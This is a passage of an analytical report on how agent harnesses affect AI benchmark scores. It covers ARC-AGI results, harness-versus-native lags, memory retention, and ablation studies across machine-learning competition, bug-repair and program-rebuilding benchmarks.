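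That comparison slightly favors o3. OpenAI had trained the preview on the benchmark's public training puzzles, and the o3 it later released was a different version. Another run of the preview reached 87.5 percent with 172 times as much computation, but the run with less computation also beat Greenblatt's score.

On ARC-AGI-2, Jeremy Berman's harness scored 29.4 percent in September 2025 by evolving written instructions for each puzzle. It cost $3,648 for 120 puzzles, or about $30 each. By 5 December, Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31 percent without a harness, at 81 cents a puzzle. ARC Prize (2025) reported that day that the company Poetiq had raised Gemini 3 Pro's score to 54 percent, at about $31 a puzzle, by using a refinement loop, which repeatedly improves an answer using feedback. Poetiq said that the same loop brought similar gains to Claude Opus 4.5.

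By 1 June 2026 a model without a harness had passed 54 percent. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the model scored 62.2 percent on ARC-AGI-2 at low reasoning effort, for $1.68 a puzzle, and 72.1 percent at high effort. Six months is an upper limit for this lag, because another model released in between may well have passed 54 percent sooner.

| Harness result | Benchmark | Later or concurrent native score | Lag |
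|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt, 43.0%, 17 June 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | o3 preview, 75.7%, 20 December 2024 | 6 months |
| Berman, 53.6%, 18 December 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | o3 preview, 75.7%, 20 December 2024 | 2 days |
| Berman, 29.4%, 16 September 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | Gemini 3 Pro, 31%, by 5 December 2025 | Under 3 months |
| Poetiq, 54%, by 5 December 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | Claude Opus 4.8, 62.2%, by 1 June 2026 | At most about 6 months |

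All these scores come from semi-private sets. The two-day lag is an accident of timing, since OpenAI must have had o3 running before Berman's entry appeared. The four cases are also far from independent, because they involve two benchmarks with the same format, and in both a program can check a proposed rule against the examples. The lag could be much longer for a task without such a check.

### Moving "behind the API"

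In December 2025, ARC Prize predicted that general refinement loops and other harness improvements would eventually move "behind the API", the interface through which outside developers send requests to a company's model. It expected the highest scores on particular tasks to still depend on specialised knowledge and checkers outside the API. *ARC-AGI-3* repeats the forecast and gives chain-of-thought prompting as an example. Outside researchers first added it on top of GPT-3, and OpenAI then developed the idea internally and sold the result as the model o1.

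The forecast has held up well on ARC-AGI-2, but "behind the API" could mean either that the model has absorbed the harness's work or that the provider now runs the harness on its own servers, and the two look the same to the customer. The price is some evidence of absorption. Opus 4.8 beat Poetiq's score for about an eighteenth of the cost, which would be hard to do if Anthropic were running a similar loop on its servers.

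Another possible explanation is that the newer models had practised on similar puzzles. ARC puzzles store each colour as a digit, and Chollet and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Deep Think wrote "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)" in its reasoning, although their prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the colours, so the model had evidently seen ARC data. A developer could go further by having a model invent puzzles, checking its solutions automatically and training it on the reasoning that worked. *ARC-AGI-3* points out that this could produce millions of puzzles.

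ARC Prize believes that ARC-like training data has helped models, but can't tell how much, or whether any company included it on purpose. Such training could still remove the need for a harness on these puzzles, but it would be a narrower kind of absorption. The short lags would then apply mainly to tasks popular enough that developers train models on them.

### The rule against harnesses in ARC-AGI-3

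When ARC-AGI-3 opened in March 2026, the best commercial model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5 percent on the semi-private set. ARC Prize kept specially built harnesses off its official leaderboard, arguing in *ARC-AGI-3* that scores from such harnesses would measure the intelligence of the people who designed them.

An experiment supported the rule. ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses, let them see only three of the public games, and then tested the harnesses on the full public set. A harness from Duke University raised Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 percent on a variant of the game TR87. On another game, BP35, the model scored 0 both with and without the harness.

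ARC Prize concluded that models could read the screen and use the controls well enough, and that harnesses don't carry over from games their builders have seen to new ones. The 97.1 percent score on TR87 is good evidence for the first conclusion. It fits less well with the second, because TR87 was not one of the three games the researchers had seen, so the harness did carry over to one new game, though it failed on another.

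Harness builders could still submit scores on the public games to the community leaderboard, which ARC Prize doesn't verify. ARC Prize also posted a demonstration harness, not included in the table, that had human knowledge of the games built in and scored 95.3 percent.

| Month in 2026 | Model with the official minimal harness, semi-private set | Best other harness on the community leaderboard, public set |
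|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6, 0.5% | Read-Grep-Bash Agent, 50.2% |
| April | – | TELL, 43.9% |
| May | GPT-5.5, 0.4% | Vision – Continual Learning, 63.1% |
| June | Claude Opus 4.8, 1.5% | Continual Harness, 20.5% |
| July | Claude Opus 5, 30.2% | Tycho, 100% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, 62.7% | – |

The two columns come from different games, so the difference between them doesn't measure the effect of a harness. ARC Prize designed the public games to be easier, and early results fit that, with Opus 4.8 scoring 4.9 percent on the public games and 1.5 percent on the semi-private ones. But ARC Prize's current testing policy describes the public set as harder, so it is unclear whether to adjust a score up or down to account for the different games.

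ARC Prize also changed the scoring. Its *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026) records that on 14 April the human baseline for each level changed from the second-best person to the median person, and that 15 games received new versions. If the second-best person finished a level in 10 actions and the median person in 14, a model that took 20 actions would have scored 25 percent under the old baseline and 49 percent under the new one.

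Because of these problems, we can't measure the lag exactly for the 50.2 percent that a harness reached in March. Astra's score of 62.7 percent in September suggests a lag of about six months, if Astra would also score above 50 percent on the public games.

The harness scores rose partly because people built better harnesses and partly because the models inside them improved. Many of the July entries have the model write a small program that imitates the game, test it against what has happened so far, and plan with it. But elaborate engineering didn't always help. ARC Prize (2026) describes the June winners of a separate competition, whose entrants used small open models. The winning team, Tufa Labs, found that its model played worse with hand-crafted tools than when it improvised in Python. The third-placed entry had components for proposing several actions and choosing between them, but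 its best run had all of them switched off.

### What the official harness threw away

In July, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 percent on the semi-private games with the official harness. OpenAI reviewed its attempts and found two reasons why it learned so little as it played. First, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Second, the harness began deleting the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters.

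Keeping the reasoning and compacting the record raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 percent and cut Sol's output to about a sixth. OpenAI gives no separate score for each setting, so how much each contributed is unknown. It estimates that the average human tester scored 48 percent.

OpenAI also trains its models with earlier reasoning kept in the conversation. A model trained that way may never have learned to write down everything it will need later, because its earlier reasoning was still available. Training can therefore make a model depend on a human-built component as well as absorb one.

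The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared Sol's 38.3 percent with the 30.2 percent that Claude Opus 5 had just scored, but Sol's score is for the public games and Opus 5's is for the semi-private ones. On the semi-private games with the official harness, Sol scored 7.8 percent and Opus 5 scored 30.2 percent.

According to the same article, Chollet responded that he still ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but accepted general settings that every API customer can use, as long as ARC Prize reports them and their cost. He said that using different settings for different companies creates "a potential parity issue". A stricter rule would also be unfair, because it would test some models without the memory features that their customers normally use.

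### GPT-6 Astra with two official harnesses

Astra's best scores of 62.7 and 99.9 percent, from September, came from two official harnesses. The minimal Standard harness is the same for every company's model and carries forward only the model's own notes. The Provider Adapter uses each company's memory features, which for Astra are retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize ran Astra with both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort.

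| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |

These are single runs on the semi-private games, so small differences mean little. The large differences show how much Astra relies on the Provider Adapter's memory. With the Standard harness, more reasoning makes up for part of the loss, but even at maximum effort Astra scores more than a third lower than with the Provider Adapter. The Provider Adapter was also cheaper at every effort level, at $17,000 to $23,000 a run compared with $26,000 to $50,000 for the Standard harness.

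With the Standard harness, Astra scored twice as high with no reasoning as with low reasoning effort. A likely explanation is that a model that can't think privately does its thinking in the reply, which the harness keeps. With low effort, some of that thinking moves into the private reasoning, which the harness discards. If there was little private reasoning to keep in the no-reasoning setting, most of the jump there from 35.2 to 96.7 percent must have come from better handling of the long conversation.

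The Standard harness seems to be essentially July's official harness under a new name. In both, the model can reread its replies but not its private reasoning, and The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* treats Sol's 7.8 percent as a Standard result. ARC Prize doesn't mention deleting old messages when it describes the Standard harness, so that could have changed. The main new feature in September was the Provider Adapter.

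On 1 June, ARC Prize rewrote the prompt to state explicitly that the model would see its reply again, because GPT and Gemini models had been replying with only an action, leaving no notes for later turns. It did not retest six earlier models, because retesting them would have cost about $40,000. Some of the spring scores below 1 percent may therefore be lower than the same models would have got in July.

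The fair comparison between the two OpenAI models is 7.8 percent in July with 62.7 percent in September. Widely repeated reports compare 7.8 with 99.9 percent, but The Next Web points out that those scores come from different harnesses. Even the fair comparison shows about an eightfold rise in roughly two months, and the memory services can't explain it, because the Standard harness leaves them out. Part of the explanation is in Astra's notes. ARC Prize found that they were unusually precise and compact, and that Astra had invented a shorthand for recording objects, rules and planned moves. Earlier harness builders had written code to make models keep such records.

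### A general agent and a specialised one

ARC Prize's two harnesses give the model no shell and no way to run code. In a comparison published in October 2026, Rodionov tested a general agent and a specialised one that both had a shell and could run code. The general agent was OpenAI's coding agent Codex with a small controller. Rodionov used it unchanged on ARC-AGI-3, a set of mazes and practical command-line tasks. The specialised agent sorted observations by level and attempt, required the model to keep a written description of how the game worked, and used a script to restart lost games. It supplied no extra rules or solutions.

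Together with OpenAI's experiment, these results show how one model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did on the same 25 public games with increasing amounts of help.

| Harness around GPT-5.6 Sol | Score on the public games |
|---|---|
| Official harness, July | 13.3% |
| With reasoning kept and compaction | 38.3% |
| General coding agent with a shell, Python and files | 89.6% |
| The same agent, told to stop and report when unsure | 91.0% |
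| The same agent, with lost games restarted by script | 93.3% |
| Agent specialised for ARC-AGI-3 | 97.9% |

The first two scores are OpenAI's and the rest are Rodionov's, at Sol's maximum reasoning effort. The conditions differed, because Rodionov's agents also received images of the screen and an explanation of levels and restarts, and could take up to 1,500 actions on a level. Even so, more than nine tenths of the rise from 13.3 to 97.9 percent came before Rodionov added any control code written for ARC-AGI-3.

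A general harness was enough to reach most of the specialised agent's 97.9 percent, though a forecaster who saw only that score might have dismissed it as the result of a bespoke harness.

When a model stopped to report, as instructed, a script rather than a human replied, reminding it of the goal and telling it to carry on. The instruction to stop and report still raised the average score for both models Rodionov tested, at every effort level. The scripted restart then recovered part of the remaining gap. It recovered a larger share for the weaker model at high effort than for Sol at maximum effort.

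| Model and effort | General agent, told to stop and report | Specialised agent | Gap in points | Share of the gap recovered by scripted restarts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high | 34.9% | 53.2% | 18 | 60% |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 52.4% | 71.1% | 19 | 48% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 77.3% | 92.2% | 15 | 49% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum | 91.0% | 97.9% | 7 | 34% |

The specialised agent outscored the general agent by about 18 points with GPT-5.5 at high effort, but by only 7 with the stronger model, Sol, at maximum effort. The smaller gap could mean that Sol had absorbed some of the specialised procedures, or just that the general agent, already at 91 percent, had little room to improve. The specialised agent gained 28 percent of the points the general agent missed with GPT-5.5 and 76 percent with Sol. Its advantage therefore shrank in points but grew as a share of the possible improvement,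 so it is unclear from these results whether Sol had absorbed any of the procedures.

The specialised agent also used more computation in every case. By Rodionov's measure of cost, it used about four and a half times as much as the general agent with GPT-5.5 at high effort, and about one and a half times as much with Sol at maximum effort. Some of its advantage may come from the extra computation, and Rodionov did not try to separate this from the effect of specialisation. Astra was not in the study, but it scored 99.9 percent with the Provider Adapter, which suggests that a specialised agent could add almost nothing, at least on the semi-private games.

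### Absorption, relocation and practice

Astra has absorbed part of the memory work in an ARC-AGI-3 harness, since it writes far more useful notes than Sol did with essentially the same harness. OpenAI's servers now do the rest, which a customer gets by changing a setting. That work still matters, because Astra scores 36 points lower at maximum effort without it.

Hand-designed game models seem to be disappearing. In spring and summer, harness builders told models to write programs that imitated each game. ARC Prize also tried Astra in PRO-LONG, an outside team's harness that let it run code. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote a route-finder, then added programs for combat and for predicting patrols. Astra evidently didn't need to run code to win these games, because it scored 99.9 percent with the Provider Adapter, which has no code execution.

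Practice on similar games could explain part of the improvement. ARC Prize made the hidden games differ from the public ones to guard against this, but a developer could still train a model on thousands of invented games in the same style. No published evidence shows that OpenAI trained Astra this way. ARC-AGI-3 scores alone wouldn't be enough to tell, so the best check is to see whether the improvement carries over to other unfamiliar games.

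Rodionov's mazes are a small test of this kind for the previous generation. At extra-high effort, replacing GPT-5.5 with Sol raised the basic general agent's score on ARC-AGI-3 from 50 to 71 percent, while its score on single mazes fell slightly, from 63 to 60 percent. This would make sense if Sol had improved at ARC-like games in particular. But Sol also used less than half as much computation on the mazes as GPT-5.5. At maximum effort, it scored 69 percent, still using less computation than GPT-5.5. So Sol did improve on the mazes, but much less than on ARC-AGI-3.

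## Controlled comparisons across weaker and stronger models

Rodionov's results did not show whether the stronger model had absorbed any of the specialised agent's procedures. Other researchers have made similar comparisons with more models and on different kinds of tasks, including machine-learning competitions and bug repair. They run each model on the same tasks with a simple harness and with an elaborate one, and the difference in scores is the gain from the elaborate harness.

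If later models absorb a harness's work, the harness should improve performance less as models get better. Suppose a planner raises a weak model's success rate from 30 to 45 percent. A later model that plans well might score 60 percent without the planner and 61 percent with it, a gain of 1 point instead of 15. If the gain were still 15 points, the planner's benefit would have persisted. The test also requires that the harness actually helped the weaker model.

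### Machine-learning competitions

*How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, 2026) studies agents that do machine-learning engineering, which means writing programs that learn from data and make predictions. Its main benchmark, MLE-bench, consists of past competitions from the website Kaggle, so researchers can check whether an agent's entry would have won a medal against human competitors. Developers of these agents have added trees of candidate solutions, special memory systems and teams of agents with different roles. Their published results rarely show how much each part adds, because the developers use different models and hardware.

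Brilliantov and colleagues ran most of their ablations with one strong open model, GLM 5.2. They changed one family of components at a time, gave every version a single A100 GPU, and allowed equal time for the versions in each comparison.

Letting the model work directly with files and code had by far the largest effect. Without this access, the model received a description of the task and the data and had to reply with a complete program, which the harness ran, returning any error message. With access, the model could look at the data, run small tests and fix its own mistakes. Even Gemma 4, a much smaller model, did better this way. The final versions of the DeepSeek V4 models benefited more than the earlier preview versions, so the gain from this component grew as the models improved. They seem to have learned in training to use a shell better rather than to do without one.

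The next comparison was between search procedures, which decide what each new attempt builds on. One always improved the latest solution, another always improved the best one, a third balanced good solutions against less explored ones, and a fourth started afresh each time. After 24 hours, the largest difference between any two procedures was 2.7 percentile points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −1.4 to 6.6, so it could easily be chance.

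Brilliantov and colleagues then removed the search procedure. In this setup, which they call Malena, GLM 5.2 managed its own search in a single session that ran for the full 24 hours, and the harness did little more than prompt it to continue whenever it stopped. Malena won medals in 59.4 percent of cases, between 6.6 and 11.9 percentage points more than the four search procedures, and all four differences were statistically significant.

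The last family of components was teamwork. The delegation component encouraged the model to hand work to background subagents. In the parallel versions, three sessions ran at once on the same machine, with or without a tool for messaging each other.

| Version | Average percentile among human entries | Medal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Single session | 66.5 (62.5 to 70.0) | 55.7% (48.2 to 62.9) |
| With delegation | 63.6 (59.3 to 68.3) | 45.2% (38.1 to 54.8) |
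| Three parallel sessions | 67.8 (64.6 to 70.6) | 52.4% (42.8 to 61.9) |
| Three parallel sessions with messages | 58.9 (53.5 to 64.1) | 33.3% (23.8 to 40.5) |

Brackets show 95 percent confidence intervals, which account for variation between runs but not for the choice of competitions. No addition gave a significant gain, and parallel sessions with messages did significantly worse than the single session. The data are still compatible with a modest benefit from parallel sessions, of as much as 6 percentile points.

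Part of the problem was choosing which entries to submit. The best entries from the sessions with messages would have won medals 53.0 percent of the time, but the submitted entries won only 33.3 percent of the time. The three sessions also shared one GPU, which keeps the comparison fair, but a company with plenty of hardware wouldn't run a team that way.

The table covers only 14 competitions. Brilliantov and colleagues left out those that Gemma 4 could already solve and those that Kimi K3, another strong model, could not. A team of agents would have the most room to help on competitions that a strong model cannot solve, so the table may understate what teams can do.

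A few simple aids still mattered. Removing only the tools for background jobs did no harm, but removing them along with the tool that reports the remaining time and hardware load cut the medal rate by about 9 points. The drop probably came from losing the clock, since even a very capable model needs an outside source to determine how much time has passed. Unrequested reminders about the time, however, lowered the medal rate by about 11 points.

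Extra components also helped in shorter sessions, limited to six hours and one full training run. Six of them together raised the medal rate by 5 points (interval 1.5 to 8.4). The finding that extra components add nothing therefore applies to a model that can work freely for a long time.

### A weaker model on the same competitions

These ablations used a strong model, so they show that the gain is now close to zero but not that it used to be larger. Brilliantov and colleagues provide some evidence on whether the gain has shrunk by comparing their single session with four published harnesses on 30 competitions, using four models.

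With GLM 5.2, the single session won medals 62.5 percent of the time, compared with 47.1 percent for the best of the four harnesses. With Kimi K3, it tied with the Arbor harness at 60 percent. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, Arbor was ahead by 5.6 points, which was not significant. Gemma 4 was the only model with which an elaborate harness clearly beat the single session on either measure. That harness, MLEvolve, keeps a tree of candidate programs and prompts the model for one program at a time.

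| Model | Single session, percentile | MLEvolve, percentile | MLEvolve's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 32.4 | 42.9 | 10.5 (6.4 to 14.7) |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 58.5 | 42.5 | −16.0 (−21.4 to −10.4) |
| GLM 5.2 | 69.7 | 54.3 | −15.4 (−18.8 to −12.1) |
| Kimi K3 | 72.8 | 63.9 | −8.9 (−11.7 to −6.1) |

MLEvolve helped the weakest model, Gemma 4, and held back the other three, which is roughly what absorption predicts. But the evidence for a trend comes from one weak model and one harness. MLEvolve's lead on medals with Gemma 4 was only 4.4 points and not significant, and another harness, AiScientist, gave Gemma 4 no clear advantage over the single session. Gemma 4 also has a context window of 256,000 tokens, compared with a million for GLM 5.2. Brilliantov and colleagues suggest that Gemma 4 may have lost important details each time the harness summarised a long session. If so, a larger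 window would reduce the need for MLEvolve even if the model were no better at planning.

The records of the runs are better evidence of absorption, because they show stronger models doing what the harness was built to do. Left to themselves, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3 built one general solution and then spent the rest of the time varying it, reusing code and trained models from earlier attempts. They tried comparatively rare techniques, and towards the end they concentrated on improving their score. Developers had written search trees and scheduled strategy switches to produce this kind of behaviour.

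Brilliantov and colleagues were also comparing their own system with other people's. They fixed bugs in the rival harnesses and tried several settings for them, which reduces the worry that the comparison was unfair but also shows how easily such details can change the results. In a trial on ten competitions with DeepSeek V4 Flash, lowering MLEvolve's reasoning effort from maximum to medium raised its medal rate from 0 to 25 percent. Shorter reasoning let it try more than three times as many programs in the same 24 hours.

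Over the same amount of time, the single session with GLM 5.2 also cost more in model usage, about $12 per run compared with about $2 for AiScientist, because it kept resending its long history. Renting the GPU for a day costs $24 to $85, though, so model usage was the smaller part of the total cost.

### Bug repair with ten models

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Model*, tested more levels of ability, using five models from each of two open families, Qwen and DeepSeek, ranked by a published index of coding skill. They tested each model in both mini-SWE-agent, the harness with a core of about 100 lines, and OpenCode, a full product with many more components. The stronger models could differ from the weaker ones in size and design as well as training, so the limits that Gai and colleagues found for students no larger than their teachers may not apply.

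On 300 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of real software problems, OpenCode's advantage over mini-SWE-agent narrowed from about 6 points with the weakest Qwen model to 2.67 with the strongest. The DeepSeek results were less regular. OpenCode hardly helped DeepSeek-R1, helped several later models more, and made almost no difference to the strongest, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which scored 34.3 percent with OpenCode and 33.7 percent with mini-SWE-agent.

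Hu and colleagues also collected scores for the older SWE-bench Verified, taking them from its public leaderboard rather than from controlled runs. The last column below gives each gain as a share of the tasks that the same model failed with mini-SWE-agent, because a model with a higher starting score has fewer failures left to fix.

| Harness compared with mini-SWE-agent | Model | Score with mini-SWE-agent | Gain in points | Gain as a share of failures |
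|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 52.8% | 9.6 | 20% |
| SWE-agent | Claude 4 Sonnet | 64.9% | 4.1 | 12% |
| OpenHands | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 52.8% | 13.6 | 29% |
| OpenHands | Claude 4 Sonnet | 64.9% | 5.5 | 16% |
| Entry listed as "Tools" | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 52.8% | 10.4 | 22% |
| Entry listed as "Tools" | Claude 4 Sonnet | 64.9% | 7.5 | 21% |
| Entry listed as "Tools" | Claude 4 Opus | 67.6% | 5.6 | 17% |

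For SWE-agent and OpenHands, the gain fell by about half even when measured as a share of failures, so having less room to improve doesn't explain the drop. For the "Tools" entry, having less room explains most of the drop between the two Sonnet models. The gain fell from 10.4 to 7.5 points but still equaled about a fifth of the later model's failures.

### Rebuilding whole programs

The pattern reversed on ProgramBench, where an agent can run a finished program to see how it behaves and must then write its own version from scratch, often tens of thousands of lines long. On a sample of 70 tasks, OpenCode did not help the weaker models more than the stronger ones, and only the newest models consistently benefited from it. Hu and colleagues saw a similar result on GitTaskBench, a set of 54 varied tasks that involve existing code repositories.

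They then ran the strongest model from each family on all 200 ProgramBench tasks with four harnesses. One was NanoHarness, which they made by adding five kinds of component to mini-SWE-agent.

| Model | With mini-SWE-agent | With NanoHarness | With OpenCode | With Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Max | 42.88 | 50.25 | 51.68 | 52.33 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 45.14 | 51.35 | 52.48 | 52.76 |

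The largest gain was 9.45 points, for Qwen3.7-Max with Claude Code. The weaker models did not run with Claude Code, so it is unclear how much they would have gained from it.

Some components of NanoHarness raised scores and others lowered them. Tools for reading, writing, editing and finding files added 4.57 points for Qwen3.7-Max and 3.54 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Subagents designed for this benchmark added 5.91 and 4.46 points. One studied the original program's behaviour, another compared the new version with it, and another reviewed the finished work. General subagents for tasks such as design or testing lowered the scores. Compressing the context cut the input by more than half but lowered the scores by 4.86 and 3.85 points, probably because the models still needed details that the harness had removed.

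The specialised subagents seem to have helped by improving how the agent investigated the original program. When rebuilding jq, a tool for processing data, Qwen3.7-Max with mini-SWE-agent ran the original 133 times but passed only 25 percent of the tests. With NanoHarness, it ran the original 43 times and passed 68 percent. On a calendar program, the model with mini-SWE-agent had the opposite problem, running the original 3 times before it started writing code. NanoHarness raised the number of runs to 45 and the share of tests passed from 62 to 75 percent.

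Knowing how much to investigate before starting work is a habit, and Ye and colleagues trained habits of this kind into a small model, so a later model may well acquire this one. Hu and colleagues also ran every model with its reasoning mode off. A model that can think before it acts might judge for itself when it has investigated enough, and the gains in ordinary use would then be smaller.

### How a gain can rise and then fall

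A harness can help only with tasks that the model would otherwise fail for a reason the harness addresses, and only if the model is good enough to use the help. As models improve, they fail fewer tasks for such reasons, but the harness lets them complete a larger share of those tasks. The gain is the number of those tasks multiplied by the share completed with the harness, as in this invented example.

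| Model and task | Tasks failed for a reason the harness addresses | Share of those rescued | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model, bug repair | 40% | 5% | 2 points |
| Middling model, bug repair | 25% | 40% | 10 points |
| Strong model, bug repair | 3% | 90% | 2.7 points |
| Strong model, whole program | 15% | 60% | 9 points |

The first three rows resemble the DeepSeek results on SWE-bench Pro, where OpenCode helped the weakest and strongest models little and helped some in between more. The strong model can still fail most of its bug repairs, as DeepSeek-V4-Pro did, if the remaining failures come from problems that better file tools won't fix, such as misreading what the user wanted. The last row shows why the same model may still need the harness for a larger job.

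If this explanation is right, the gains on ProgramBench should also start to shrink within a few generations of models. If they keep growing, the components involved are persistent, at least for work of that size. Hu and colleagues' data aren't yet enough to tell which is the case.

The conflict with Brilliantov and colleagues is also smaller than it looks. They built their "minimal" session on OpenCode, which is the elaborate harness in Hu and colleagues' comparison. A strong model can benefit from OpenCode's file tools and still gain nothing from a search tree or a team on top of them. Simple harnesses now include more than they used to, so a forecaster who reads that harnesses no longer help should check what the simple version contained.

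### A prediction that failed on harder questions

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models on GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants that require web searches, file reading and several steps of reasoning. Starace ran each model in three harnesses: a simple loop, a planner followed by an executor, and a team of planner, actor and rater. Before collecting any data, Starace predicted that the choice of harness would matter less for the three leading models than for the other two.

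The results on the easier questions gave the prediction some support. The best harness beat the worst by 23 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest of the Anthropic models, and by 4 to 13 points for the leading models. The prediction failed on the harder questions. After Starace excluded runs spoiled by a software fault, the gap between the best and worst harnesses was 28 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 22 for the less capable Claude Sonnet 4.6. It was only 6 points for GPT-5.5, also a leading model, so being a leading model does not explain the large gap for Opus 4.7.

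The experiment has serious weaknesses. The simple loop had a web browser, while the other two harnesses had a search tool and a text editor, so some of the 28 points may come from better tools rather than better organisation. Reasoning was off for every model, and half of the combinations of model, harness and difficulty had missing runs. Even so, as in ProgramBench, a strong model gained a lot from structure on harder work.

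Research on teams of agents has produced similarly mixed results. *Single-agent or Multi-agent Systems?* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that the advantage of teams over single agents shrank as models improved. According to *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026), a large study, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), found that teams helped little and sometimes hurt once a single agent was already doing well.

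*Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) tested that claim on customer-service tasks, and a single agent did better than a team at every level of model ability. A team gains little when customers reveal what they want one message at a time, because nobody can divide up the work in advance. This team was also hampered because its planner could not see descriptions of the tools. When the planner ordered a change to a record, the agent that had the descriptions carried out the order as issued only 25 percent of the time. Since the team did not help weaker models either, its failure to help stronger ones is not evidence of absorption.

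### Components that get in each other's way

Ming Liu (2026), in *More Is Not Always Better*, studied how five common components interact: planning, tool use, memory, structured reasoning and reflection, in which the model reviews its own work after each step. Liu tested all 32 on/off combinations of these components on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. One benchmark, HotpotQA, has questions that require combining facts from several documents. Its scores run from 0 to 1 and measure how closely the words of an answer match the correct one.

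Over ten repetitions, tool use alone scored 0.233 and all five components together scored 0.177. On school mathematics problems, tool use with structured reasoning and reflection scored 43 percent, while tool use alone scored 22 percent and all five components scored 24 percent. Using all five was therefore a poor choice on both benchmarks, but the best selection of components depended on the task.

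The extra components were less harmful in larger models. On HotpotQA, adding reflection to tool use lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's score by 0.072 and raised a 70-billion-parameter model's score by the same amount. Claude Haiku 4.5's scores stayed between 0.395 and 0.398 across the tested numbers of components, which ranged from one to five.

The results for the larger models come from single runs on 100 questions, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain. Picking the best of many combinations also favours those that scored well by chance. Liu's ten repetitions make chance an unlikely explanation for the small model's result, but not for the others.

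These results show that "no difference" can be misleading in the shrinking-gain test. Haiku can do without planning and memory on these questions, but that doesn't show it has absorbed them, because the small Llama model was already better off without them. A full harness can also hide a useful component behind harmful ones. On the 70-billion-parameter model, reflection alone raised the score to 0.441, but comparing only the full set (0.372) with tool use alone (0.369) would suggest that the other four components did nothing.

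### Thirty-five releases with the same model

Developers change their harnesses constantly, so some of the apparent progress in models could come from harnesses. Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* by running 35 successive releases of Qwen Code, a coding agent, with the same Qwen model. They ran each release twice on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified.

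The average release solved 30.5 percent of the tasks, and later releases did not do significantly better. The best score, 39 percent, came from one of the earliest. Average token use per task rose from about 391,000 in the first nine releases to about 668,000 in the latest. Instructions and tool descriptions grew by about 8 percent, and the model took about 18 percent more turns. These two increases compound because the harness resends the whole conversation at every turn.

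Some of the variation in scores between releases was noise. Two runs of the same release on the same task agreed 87.7 percent of the time, which implies a standard error of roughly 2.5 points in each release's score. A 5-point change from one release to the next is therefore weak evidence of a real difference, though the full range from 23 to 39 percent is wider than this noise would usually produce. Each task had a ten-minute limit, which could lower the scores of releases that do more work.

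This experiment used only one model, so it can't show whether gains shrink as models improve. It does show that a harness can grow for months without measurably improving a model's score on a benchmark, so the size of a harness is a poor guide to how much a result depended on it. The newer features may help on other work or with later models, or they may be unneeded, like the parts Anthropic's engineers removed from their own harness.

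### Practice, ceilings and small samples

The evidence for shrinking gains is strongest in bug repair, which is also the task that developers have had the most reason to train on. Hu and colleagues suggest this as a reason why stronger models depend less on the harness when repairing bugs. If they are right, the models would have absorbed the procedure for one familiar kind of job, as may have happened with ARC puzzles, and would still need a harness for an unfamiliar one.

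*SWE-EVO* (2025) shows that a model can do well on familiar bug reports but much worse on the larger changes that take a program from one version to the next. GPT-5.2 solved 72.8 percent of SWE-bench Verified with only a command line, but 22.9 percent of the SWE-EVO tasks. Those tasks are much longer, so they would be harder even if no developer had trained on bug reports. A cleaner test would use new bug reports of the usual size, from projects the models had not seen, and check whether the gain from a harness shrinks as much there. MLE-bench has a similar weakness, because its competitions are public. Brilliantov and colleagues therefore also used NatureBench, in which agents try to beat published scientific results, and again found no significant advantage for the two elaborate harnesses they tried.

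Scores near the maximum are a smaller problem for these studies than they were for ARC-AGI-3. The strongest DeepSeek model still failed about two thirds of the tasks on SWE-bench Pro, so OpenCode had many failures left to fix but didn't fix them. Scores could still have a limit below the maximum if many of the remaining tasks have faulty tests or unclear instructions. No harness could help with those tasks, so the gain from a harness would shrink as models solved more of the others.

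Small samples are the most serious problem. Across the Qwen models, OpenCode's advantage fell from 6 to 2.67 points, or from 18 extra tasks solved to 8, out of 300. Hu and colleagues give no confidence intervals. If the two harnesses had different outcomes on 10 percent of the tasks with each model, the change in OpenCode's advantage would have a standard error of about 2.6 points, so a fall of 3.3 points could easily be chance. The steady narrowing across five models makes the trend more believable than the two end points alone would, but a larger test is needed to confirm it.

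*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, by Vats and Golev, tested two models with three harnesses on 50 command-line tasks. Success rates for the same model differed by up to 8 points between harnesses, but only the largest difference was distinguishable from zero. With 50 tasks, even fairly large differences can be due to chance. Token use varied much more, with some harnesses using up to 40 times as many tokens as others for each task solved.

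## What developers removed from working agents and what they kept
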